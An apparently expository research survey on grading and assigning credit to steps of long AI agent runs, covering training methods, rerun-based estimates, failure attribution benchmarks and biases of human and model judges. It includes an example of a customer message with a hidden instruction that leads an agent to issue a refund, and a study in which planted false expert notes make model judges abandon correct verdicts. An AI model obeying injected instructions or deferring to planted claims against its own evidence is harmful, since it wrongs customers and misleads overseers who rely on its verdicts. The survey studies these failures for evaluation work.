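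GiGPO is a training method that compares actions that different runs took from the same position. GRPO, the standard method it was compared with, gives every action in a run the same credit. The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model trained in the simulated environments ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Training method | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
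| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

Sharing credit between neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's success rate in ALFWorld to 96.9 percent. Agents trained with HCAPO finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The rescoring took only 8.3 percent of the training time.

These results show that credit for individual steps helps training, but they are weaker evidence that hindsight helps. HCAPO leads GiGPO by about one percentage point, which is well within the variation between training runs. Its lead over GRPO depends on whose GRPO results one uses. Zhu and colleagues list 75.4 percent for GRPO in WebShop, which is higher than HCAPO's 73.8.

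Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, identify a gap between HCAPO and the theory behind it. HCAPO measures the probability a model assigns to an action when given the outcome, but not the probability it assigns without the outcome. An agent that opens the obvious file gets a high score because opening that file was always likely, whether or not it led to success. RELACE computes both probabilities for each action and divides one by the other.

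With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE succeeded 96.35 percent of the time in ALFWorld and 79.43 percent in WebShop, 9.35 and 10.93 percentage points above HCAPO's published results. RELACE also compares actions taken from the same position, as GiGPO does, so the extra scoring may account for only part of the gain. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". A model may rate an action as more plausible when told that the run succeeded, even if the run would have succeeded without that action.

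Both methods multiply the hindsight weight by the final reward, so if a failed run earns zero, every step in it gets zero, however useful it was. *TRCA* (2026) adds that hindsight methods may depend on successful runs, which are scarce early in training.

Credit based on final results also includes luck in what happened afterwards. In the coding example, the results of attempts from the second segment onwards have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The choice between writing the test and skipping it accounts for 0.0025 of that, or 1 percent. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces a step's credit when most of the variation comes from later events, and keeps it when the variation comes from the action itself. This makes training steadier, but a grader who followed the same rule would give almost no credit for writing the test, even though it was the right choice.

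### Measuring loss against the best move

Chess players judge a move by comparing it with the best one available. A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions, scores the position after the move played and after the move it would have chosen. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives the example of a move that left Black 0.19 pawns worse off than the engine's choice. A loss of zero is the best possible result. The engine's choice need not be perfect for this comparison, since it is on average better than any human's. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes how researchers also use such losses to estimate a player's strength from the moves alone.

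A loss in pawns means different things in different positions. Losing the equivalent of one pawn may turn a draw into a defeat, but it changes nothing for a player who is winning easily. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) therefore converts each evaluation into a chance of winning and defines the loss as

loss = chance of winning after the best move − chance of winning after the move played

*LLM CHESS* (2025) grades language models by how much each move lowers their chance of winning, and sorts the bad moves into inaccuracies, mistakes and blunders. A chess engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will play the engine's moves, so the chance before a move already includes the best reply, and a player can at most match that standard. In the similar baseball subtraction, V assumes an average batter, so a good batter can exceed the standard.

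The mark depends on what the action is compared with. Writing the test had a Q of 0.60, which was 0.05 better than the agent's usual choice and equal to the best of the two options in the table. Suppose the agent could also have asked the user for an example that made the program fail, with a Q of 0.70. Writing the test would then score 0.10 below the best action, but it would still beat the agent's usual choice if the agent never thought of asking. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is improving may prefer to compare the action with the agent's usual choice, while someone looking for missed opportunities needs to compare it with the best action.

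Chess has no dice or hidden pieces, so the opponent's reply is the only new information to separate from the player's choice. Even so, a move's grade depends on who is assumed to play the rest of the game. *Game Intelligence* (2023) criticises existing measures for assuming that the engine plays both sides. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared humans and engines that had reached positions with the same expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Their average final scores differed by about 0.08, and by somewhat more later in the game and when the advantage was larger. A human player may therefore get too high a grade for a move that leads to a position only an engine could win.

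Small losses are also hard to judge. *Hallucinations on the Board* left out 60 of its 325 positions because the move played lost between 10 and 20 percentage points, a range where human annotators often disagree with the engine for sound practical reasons.

For agent tasks, the main obstacle is finding the best action. A chess engine can examine every legal move because the number is limited, but an agent can write any command, so a grader can only sample some alternatives and estimate Q for each.

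Sampling error can make a good action look like a mistake when a grader compares it with the best of several alternatives. Suppose a grader compares eight equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.07 above the true value on average, because the grader picked it for being the highest. The actions will therefore appear to lose about 0.07 on average against the best, although none of them was a mistake. Comparing more alternatives increases this error. Rerunning the task several times from each alternative reduces it by making the estimates more accurate.

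## Can rerunning a task from the middle measure a segment's contribution?

Rerunning a task can also replace the estimator. A developer saves the state of the task at the start and end of a segment, has the agent continue many times from each saved state, and counts the successes. If 110 of 200 continuations succeed from the start of the segment and 130 of 200 succeed from its end, V rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and the segment's grade is +0.10. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called VinePPO that estimates the value of intermediate states this way, without a trained value network.

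The saved state has to include the agent's context as well as its environment. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for resuming coding runs, saves both, but only between turns, because an agent partway through a turn has already committed to its remaining tool calls. According to *Returning to Development States* (2026), a copy of the whole machine is much more valuable when important parts of the task's state are outside the code, for example in databases or running services.

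A saved state also contains facts that the agent hasn't found yet. When the coding agent's test exposed a second bug, the segment earned −0.10 because the estimate before the test, 0.55, didn't account for the bug. Every saved copy of the program contains the bug, so rerunning would put V before the test at 0.35 instead. V after the test is still 0.45, so the segment would earn +0.10.

Rerunning doesn't remove the effect of luck in the agent's own choices. A lucky guess about which file to open still gets a lot of credit, because few reruns from before that step will open the same file.

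### Replacing one step

Some methods replace a single action and then continue, which asks a different question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, choose up to four steps in a coding run. They restore the state before each one, have the agent take a different action, and let it finish the task once. The step's score is the original run's result minus the new one. On average, this equals

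Q(action taken) − average Q of the alternative actions

With the second bug present, the coding agent succeeds 45 percent of the time if it writes the test and 25 percent if it skips it. The test's replacement score would average 0.45 − 0.25 = +0.20, twice the credit from rerunning. Rerunning gives less credit because it compares writing the test with what the agent usually does, which already includes writing the test half the time, while the replacement score compares it only with skipping the test. Replacement scores also don't add up to the final result, because each one compares the run with a different alternative.

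Comparing one pair of continuations can only give a score of −1, 0 or +1. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent read a test file early on and eventually fixed the bug. When it read the documentation instead, it failed, so reading the test file scored +1. They point out that one such comparison doesn't establish what an action contributed. They can train on these scores because they collect up to 96,000 of them, but someone grading a single segment needs many continuations from the same point.

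### The cost of precision

If n continuations run from each end of a segment and the chance of success is close to p at both, then

standard error of the credit = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.5/200) = 0.05, so a credit of 0.10 equals two standard errors. A credit half as large needs four times as many continuations to equal two standard errors.

| Credit equal to two standard errors | Continuations at each boundary | Total for ten boundaries |
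|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 8,000 |

These figures are for V near 0.5, where the most continuations are needed. Near 0.9, a credit of 0.10 needs only 72 at each boundary. With V near 0.5 and 200 continuations at each boundary, a true credit of 0.10 will reach the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 390.

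For a run cut into ten segments, the chance of success has to be estimated at the start and at each of the nine boundaries between segments. The end needs no estimate because the result is known. Continuations from later boundaries are shorter, so if the segments are equally long, one continuation from each of the ten points takes as much time as 5.5 full runs, and 200 from each take as much as 1,100. For a six-hour task, that is 6,600 hours of agent time. Running the continuations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total agent time.

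In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, each task took models an average of 94 minutes and cost $48.40. At that price, 1,100 full runs would cost about $53,000. The reruns would probably cost more, because the agent resends its growing history at every step, which makes late steps more expensive. The first, second and third hours accounted for 18, 31 and 51 percent of the benchmark's spending. If a single run followed the same pattern, measuring its ten boundaries would cost about $64,000.

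Researchers usually run far fewer attempts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and ran each model three times per task. That made 756 attempts in total, fewer than half the continuations needed to grade one run at ten boundaries.

### Getting by with fewer continuations

One way to save is to give the two sets of continuations the same random numbers, so that neither set has better luck. Simulation researchers call these common random numbers. If paired results then have correlation r, the formula becomes

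standard error of the credit = √(2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n)

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of continuations needed at each boundary, from 200 to 100. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used shared random numbers to compare language models and needed up to 75 percent fewer samples. But they tested single answers to benchmark questions, such as mathematics problems, rather than long runs with tools.

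The saving would probably be smaller for agents. Continuations from the start of a segment must redo the segment's work, so they soon use the random numbers for different decisions than continuations from its end do. A developer can still match events in the environment, such as which tool calls fail or which simulated customer appears.

Measuring fewer boundaries is simpler. Longer segments can also have larger credits, which take fewer continuations to measure. Three boundaries separated by credits of about 0.20 would take 150 continuations instead of 2,000. A grader could use an estimator that takes little compute to find the segments where V seems to change most, then use the reruns there. In training, He and colleagues use a related rule and branch only at steps where the model is most uncertain about its next action.

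Reruns are also more practical for checking an estimator than for grading every segment. Suppose a developer takes 100 refactoring segments from different runs and makes five continuations from the start of each segment and five from its end, or 1,000 in all. The standard error would be about 0.32 for the credit of any one segment, but about 0.03 for the average over all 100. That is precise enough to show whether an estimator gives refactoring 0.10 too much credit on average.

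Saving and restoring the states also takes time. In Li and colleagues' system, this took 36 seconds for each batch of 64 runs, compared with 28 seconds for the continuations. Specialised systems such as *DeltaBox* (2026) do it in milliseconds, so the continuations take up most of the time.

### Does a restored run match the original?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can establish why an agent failed just by reading the transcript, because something that often accompanies failure may not cause it. In one benchmark of attacks on agents, responses from online services carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but 84.6 percent of the tasks they classified delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

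One proposal is that researchers who blame part of an agent's history for what happened later should restore a saved state, change only that part, and let the agent continue. They should also report how often an unedited restored run matches the original, since a faulty restoration could itself change what happens.

Their own test shows how easily this can go wrong. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, at a rate of 5 percent in one condition and 20 percent in the other. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They restored each state five times and compared the continuations with one another and with the live run.

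| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, random position also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The environment used a sequence of random numbers to decide which calls failed. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of that sequence, but the restored copies started again from the beginning. The copies all had the same failures, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the live run.

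The final grade did not change in any of the 24 states, because the program kept retrying failed calls until they worked. Checking only the final results would therefore have missed the fault. The experiment doesn't show whether the grade would also stay the same for a language-model agent, which may change its plan after a failed call.

A restored state can differ from the live state and still be used to estimate V, as long as continuations from both would succeed equally often. Restoring the random number generator to the same position every time would be a mistake, because if all 200 continuations meet the same tool failures, they measure the chance of success given those failures rather than in general. Each continuation should have its own random numbers, unless the developer is deliberately pairing it with a continuation from another boundary.

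Other faults can bias the success rate itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a second environment kept using an in-memory copy of the database after its files were restored, without reporting an error. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving agents' states, warns that taking a snapshot during a game can alter the timing and so change the outcome. Li and colleagues ran the correct solution to each coding task three times and discarded tasks whose test results varied, which removed 6.8 percent of one collection and 9.4 percent of another.

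### Finding the step that caused a failure

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses reruns to find the step responsible for a failure. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful action is issuing the refund, but the agent made the mistake earlier, when it decided to give the refund.

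Shah's method keeps every step before a chosen one, then has the same model redo that step and continue from there, several times. But all the later steps change too. Suppose the agent refuses the refund 60 percent of the time when it decides afresh. Redoing the harmless order lookup will also prevent the refund 60 percent of the time, because the agent has to decide again. Shah therefore blames the point of commitment, which is the latest step at which a rerun still makes a detectable difference.

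Redoing a step and continuing is the same as continuing from the state just before it, so these success rates are estimates of V. Subtracting V before each step from V after it also identifies the bad decision in this example. V is 0.60 before and after the lookup, so the lookup scores 0. V then falls to 0 with the decision, so the decision scores −0.60.

The two methods can disagree when V falls in stages. Suppose one step lowers V from 0.80 to 0.10 and the next lowers it to 0. Subtraction assigns most of the blame to the first step. The point-of-commitment rule assigns the blame to the second, if there are enough reruns to detect a V of 0.10.

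Neither method handles mistakes well when they cause a failure only in combination. Shah tested this with an artificial three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redone, so V starts at 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. After one mistake V is 0.70, and after both it is 0. Subtraction attributes a drop of 0.21 to the earlier mistake and 0.70 to the later one, although both were equally necessary for the failure.

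The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes this dependence on order. It adds the steps in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Here each mistake accounts for 0.21 if counted first and 0.70 if counted second, which averages to 0.455. Shah's program, which samples some of the orders, estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for the irrelevant third step. The total was 0.909, compared with the true 0.91.

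This takes a lot of computation for a real task, because ten segments can be kept or redone in 1,024 combinations. Some combinations may also make no sense, such as keeping an edit to a file when the redone earlier step never created that file. The equal split isn't always what a grader wants, either. If the agent could see the earlier mistake and had a good chance to correct it, the later step arguably deserves more of the blame.

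Shah checked the methods against known answers only in small artificial models, so their accuracy on real agent runs remains untested.

### Repairing a failure with one action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replace actions in failed runs to test how well models can diagnose failures. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. Each of 13 models read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the state before that step and checked that the environment reproduced every earlier response exactly. They then made the replacement and had the original agent continue from there five times.

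They also ran five continuations with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate. This control matters because an agent given another try may succeed without any help. When they picked steps at random and kept the original action, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded.

The best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring one raised it by 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

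In a second test, models watched a run as it happened and could replace one irreversible action before the agent took it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 30.6 points on the failing runs, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference.

A successful repair doesn't show where the agent went wrong. If the agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and issued the wrong refund at step 40, a model can repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the refund. Canale and Soulis count both repairs as right because they want to find corrections that work.

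The control continuations can also serve as estimates of V, though one run shows how rough an estimate from five continuations is. In that run, the agent failed after 44 steps because it sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43.

| Point in the run | Successful continuations | Estimated V |
|---|---|---|
| After step 34 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 |
| After step 42 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| After step 43, the email | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |

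Subtraction gives the email a score of −0.40, with a standard error of about 0.28. The steps from 35 to 42 score +0.60, but they may not have helped that much, or at all. Five continuations were enough for Canale and Soulis because they averaged over 62 failures. Their whole study used 6,258 continuations, which at 200 per boundary would cover about three runs with ten boundaries each. They used small models and estimate that running the continuations with a frontier model would take 10 to 100 times as much computing.

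### Tasks that nobody can rerun

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A developer can restore the account name but can't make the recipient forget the message. Rerunning the task 200 times from just before the agent sent the message could send many more messages to real people.

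The same problem arises when an agent places orders, moves money, negotiates with a supplier or changes a system that customers are using. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, say it also arises in tasks that depend on hidden state or on outside services that change over time. A web search repeated a week later may return different pages, in which case the continuations don't start from the position the agent faced.

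Developers can sometimes substitute a simulation, as Canale and Soulis did with their refunds and emails. V is then the agent's chance of success with simulated customers, who may be more patient or more predictable than real ones. Recorded responses are more faithful but less flexible. Li and colleagues recorded web responses for the few coding tasks that needed them, and had to exclude a task if the agent sent a request that didn't match the recording. In a negotiation, the agent would soon say something that had no recorded reply in almost every continuation.

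## How well do people and models grade segments, and would an estimated outcome help?

If nobody can rerun a task, a grader has to judge its segments by reading the record. People and language models already grade agents this way, and researchers have recently measured how well they do it.

### Grading computer use one step at a time

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 25 people grade agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, about nine each, and an agent has to complete each subgoal before starting the next. For every step, an annotator marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Producing the 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours.

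A more experienced reviewer also labelled each task before seeing the annotator's labels. The table shows how well the annotator and reviewer agreed, and how well the best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and 100 is perfect.

| Question about each step | Agreement between people (kappa) | Second person's F1 | Model judge's F1 |
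|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge recognised a finished subgoal almost as well as a person did, but it was much worse at telling whether an unfinished one could be finished. Of the four questions, that one is closest to a forecast. People marked subgoals as impossible 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for the judge with reasoning switched off and 5.1 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Agents also overestimate their own chance of success, so a model's estimate of V may be too high when an agent is stuck.

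People also found progress harder to judge than completion. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a grader could reasonably say it did or didn't make progress, depending on whether the feature or the bug matters more.

An agent can also make progress on a subgoal without raising V much. Opening the right file, for example, hardly changes the chance of success if the agent would almost certainly have opened it anyway. Scoring segments by the change in V can also miss wasted steps. In a run where it completed every subgoal, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. With plenty of time left, V would barely fall during those steps, so the segment would score about zero, while a person rating it directly would probably mark it as poor.

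### Judges that flag good work

A judge that catches most faults may be flagging most runs, faulty or not. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested for this with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly. A program then made 300 faulty runs by copying the correct ones and planting one fault in each copy, such as a refund issued without checking that the customer was eligible. The paired difference in the table is the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of their clean originals it flagged.

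| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The smallest model caught 99 percent of the faults, but it also flagged every clean run, so it was useless. The first judge's paired difference is smaller than 61 minus 33 because each faulty run is compared only with its own original, and this judge flagged some kinds of request far more often than others.

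Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and reply could not detect these faults, yet it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of each type. The same model flagged all 200 of them when it checked every step. But checking every step hardly helped it notice invented promises to the customer, which some faults added to the reply using one of four sentences. The model flagged one of these sentences every time and the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. Its paired difference on these faults was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the judge that saw only the request and reply.

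The grading instructions mattered as well as the evidence. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its paired difference on those four types of fault was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. A grader asked whether "the run went well" may therefore overlook a bad segment even when it can see that segment. Mohammadi used planted faults and scripted runs, so these figures may not apply to real agents' mistakes.

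### Naming the decisive step from a transcript

Much of the research on reading agents' records has the narrower aim of finding the step that caused a failure. Who&When, a widely used collection of 184 failed runs, marks the decisive error in each. This is the earliest step where correcting the mistake would have led to success, provided everything afterwards also went right.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to name that step and compared the answers with those from their own method, which tracks whether the agent later repairs each error. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact step.

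| Failed runs | Average steps | Seven models | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated subset | 9 | 29–47% | 48% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted subset | 52 | 12–28% | 22% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 29 | 42–53% | 53% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, coding | 120 | 7–17% | 24% |

The models did worst on the long coding runs. People also found these harder to grade. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for customer service.

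Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, nearly eight per run, but only one per run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62 percent of the others. A grader who only looks for mistakes in a long run will therefore usually find many that did not decide the result.

Later errors can also be more noticeable than the one that caused them. In one Who&When run, the agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the next steps trying to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method gives each step an error score, then passes part of that score back to the earlier steps that the step seems to depend on. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it found the exact step in 47.6 percent of the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5 percent of the hand-crafted ones.

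A method can score well without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on three sets of customer-service failures. In most of these runs the agent gave up, and the labelling rule marked that point as the decisive step. A GPT-4o judge scored lower than always naming the last step because it tended to look for an earlier cause. Another judge's accuracy on one set rose from 41 to 85 percent when it was given the labelling rule, so most of its apparent errors came from using a different definition.

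They also used the correct actions to check whether and when each failure became unavoidable. Only 66 of 596 customer-service failures, or 11 percent, contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach. In the rest, an ideal agent could still have completed the task from the point where the real one stopped.

This check assumes a perfect successor, so V stays at 1 until the agent does something irreversible or stops. If V is instead the agent's own chance of success, it can fall much earlier. Suppose an agent misunderstands a customer, searches in the wrong place, becomes confused and gives up, while its own chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.40, 0.15 and then 0. The decisive-step label would mark the step where the agent gave up, while the credits would spread the loss over several segments. The credits would be more useful to someone trying to improve the agent, provided the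 estimates were right.

Who&When Pro, a newer collection, avoids having to guess the cause of a failure afterwards. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting a single error into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CatchBench* (2026) lists several smaller collections labelled by hand, including 204 failed runs of computer-using agents and 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors. Except for the last of these, which marks errors throughout a run, such collections provide little information about the quality of ordinary segments, since a run with one decisive error may also contain 50 good steps and 50 mediocre ones.

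### When the grader knows the result

All these graders know the run failed. People judge decisions more harshly when they know the result was bad, even if they learn nothing new about the decision from it. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students' ratings of the decision averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 on average.

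The original study was small, and each student saw both versions of every case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people who each saw only one version. The difference in ratings was larger, at 0.77 standard deviations or more. Even people who said the result should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when the patient survived.

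The result can sometimes be legitimate evidence because, as Baron and Hershey note, it may reveal something about what the decision maker knew. If a shuttle explodes, we can reasonably suspect that somebody ignored a warning. An agent's record already shows most of what the agent had seen, so the result should matter less for agents. But a failed test may still help a grader find a bug that was visible all along.

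Professionals make the same mistake. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar. Of these, 2,387 went in and 10,679 stayed out, according to Page's article for The Conversation. The researchers compared shots taken from within 45 centimetres of each other and found no visible difference in the players' skill. Yet the players whose shots went in received higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match. According to UTS (2019), Page's university, a lucky goal helped a player more if it was critical to the match result.

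Subtraction alone would not remove this bias. A goal that goes in off the post raises a team's chance of winning as much as any other goal, and more in a close match, so its scorer would get the same undeserved credit. To avoid this, the grader would have to estimate the chance of scoring at the moment the ball left the player's foot.

Hiding a run's result from graders should help with any grading method. They can rate a segment from 1 to 10 without knowing the result as easily as they can forecast it. The advantage of asking for a forecast is that whoever organises the grading has to hide the result, because nobody can sensibly forecast a result they have already seen.

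### One false note

Model judges can be swayed in a similar way, even when they can check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models an agent's full record and tools for inspecting the finished work. They then added one sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found either that all the requirements were met or that some were not, whichever contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. The false note overturned up to 40 percent of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

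In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave the run 0.99. With the note in place, it confirmed the same 200 rows but gave the run 0.70 and failed it.

In 67 to 75 percent of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the note. Their longer investigations ended in reversals more often than their shorter ones, while the open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern.

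Confident remarks swayed the judges more than cautious ones, and remarks from a supposed expert swayed them more than remarks from another model. But even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure was more harmful than a false report of success. Brown and colleagues tried simple remedies, which reduced the harmful reversals but also made the judges reject remarks that would have corrected a mistake.

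*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how a previous score left in a judge's context can similarly influence its next one. In the case used to test remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. A model that grades ten segments in a single conversation may therefore give marks too close to its earlier ones.

### Three ways to grade a segment

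A grader can rate each segment directly, check it against a list of conditions (a rubric), or forecast success at each boundary and subtract.

*TRCA*, which uses rubrics to train agents, shows how the second method works. Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions for each type of task. Evidence conditions cover useful information the agent might find, and execution conditions cover parts of the task it might complete. A third list covers invalid actions, such as commands the environment can't carry out, which lose points. One part of the training reward is

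reward for a step = Φ(after) − Φ(before)

where Φ is the weighted share of evidence and execution conditions the agent has met so far. This is the same subtraction as before, with a checklist in place of the chance of success. An agent earns nothing in this part of the reward for meeting the same condition twice.

Suppose a rubric for the coding task has four conditions worth 0.25 each: reproduce the reported bug, identify any related bugs, repair them all, and submit work that passes. The rubric and the direct ratings below are invented, and the forecast credits come from the original example.

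| Segment | Direct rating | Rubric credit | Forecast credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduces the bug | Good | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| 2. Writes a test that exposes a second bug | Good | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| 3. Fixes both bugs | Good | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| 4. Refactors code that needed no change | Poor | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5. Submits, and passes | Routine | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The agent gains credit for finding the second bug under the rubric but loses credit under the forecast. But the rubric can show that the repair mattered more than reproducing the bug only if its author set the weights that way. In *TRCA*, a condition also stays met once the agent has met it, so Φ can't fall. If the refactoring had broken the repair, Φ would have stayed at 0.75, although the chance of success might have dropped to 0.20.

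The methods ask different things of the grader and invite different errors.

| Method | What the grader has to judge | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How well the agent did this segment | Outcome bias, and different standards between graders |
| Rubric | Which listed conditions the segment met | Good or bad work that the list leaves out |
| Forecast and subtract | How likely this agent is to succeed, before and after | Overconfidence, errors in two estimates, and credit for luck |

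Direct rating takes the least preparation and can cover anything in the record, including wasted effort. But one grader may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and neither can be proved wrong. A rubric splits the judgment into smaller questions, which are easier to answer if they are about completed work. In OSWorld-Pro, the model judge nearly matched people on whether the agent had completed a subgoal. However, someone has to think of the right conditions for the rubric in advance, and an agent may find a good solution that meets few of them.

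Forecasting requires the most knowledge, because the grader must understand the task, the agent's abilities and how much time remains. But the finished runs show whether the forecasts were calibrated. The grader also can't give every segment a high mark, because the credits must add up to the result minus the starting estimate.

None of these studies had graders forecast success at each boundary and then compared the differences with direct ratings of the same segments. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, made a more indirect comparison. They scored each action by how much reinforcement learning had changed the probability that a model would take it:

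score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a positive constant. If training halved an action's probability, its score is −0.69β. They prove that for an ideally trained model this score equals Q − V, the credit for the choice of an action, with Q and V measured in the reward used for training. On Who&When, they named the step with the lowest score as the decisive error, and came close to the accuracy of a method trained specifically for that job.

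This result suggests that changes in value contain some of the information people use when they assign blame. It doesn't show that a person's or a model's forecasts would also contain that information. The scores also describe the trained model's choices, which may differ from those of the agent that produced the run. The labels identify only one bad step per run.

### A proposed grading procedure

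The following procedure is a proposal based on these findings, not an established method.

1. **Choose the boundaries first.** Cut the record where the agent finishes or abandons a subgoal. Add a cut just before the output of an important test or search arrives, to separate the agent's choice from the news. Whoever makes the cuts should not know the result, which might tempt them to isolate a step that looks decisive only in hindsight.
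2. **Hide anything that reveals the result.** This includes other graders' marks, comments from users and the total length of the run. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of runs, the number of steps alone distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716.
3. **Reveal one segment at a time.** At each boundary, ask how many of 100 copies of this agent would succeed if they continued from there with the remaining time. Give graders the agent's usual pass rate on similar tasks as a starting point, and don't let them change earlier answers.
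4. **Have a separate group rate the same segments directly.** They should also work without knowing the result. Comparing the two groups would provide the missing test.
5. **Keep the graders independent.** With model judges, use different models. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from taking a majority vote of three answers from the same model.
6. **Include some known cases.** Plant faults in copies of good segments, and check that the graders mark the faulty versions lower than the originals.
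7. **Show the result last.** Graders can then add a second mark if it has drawn their attention to something they missed, but the first mark should stay on record.

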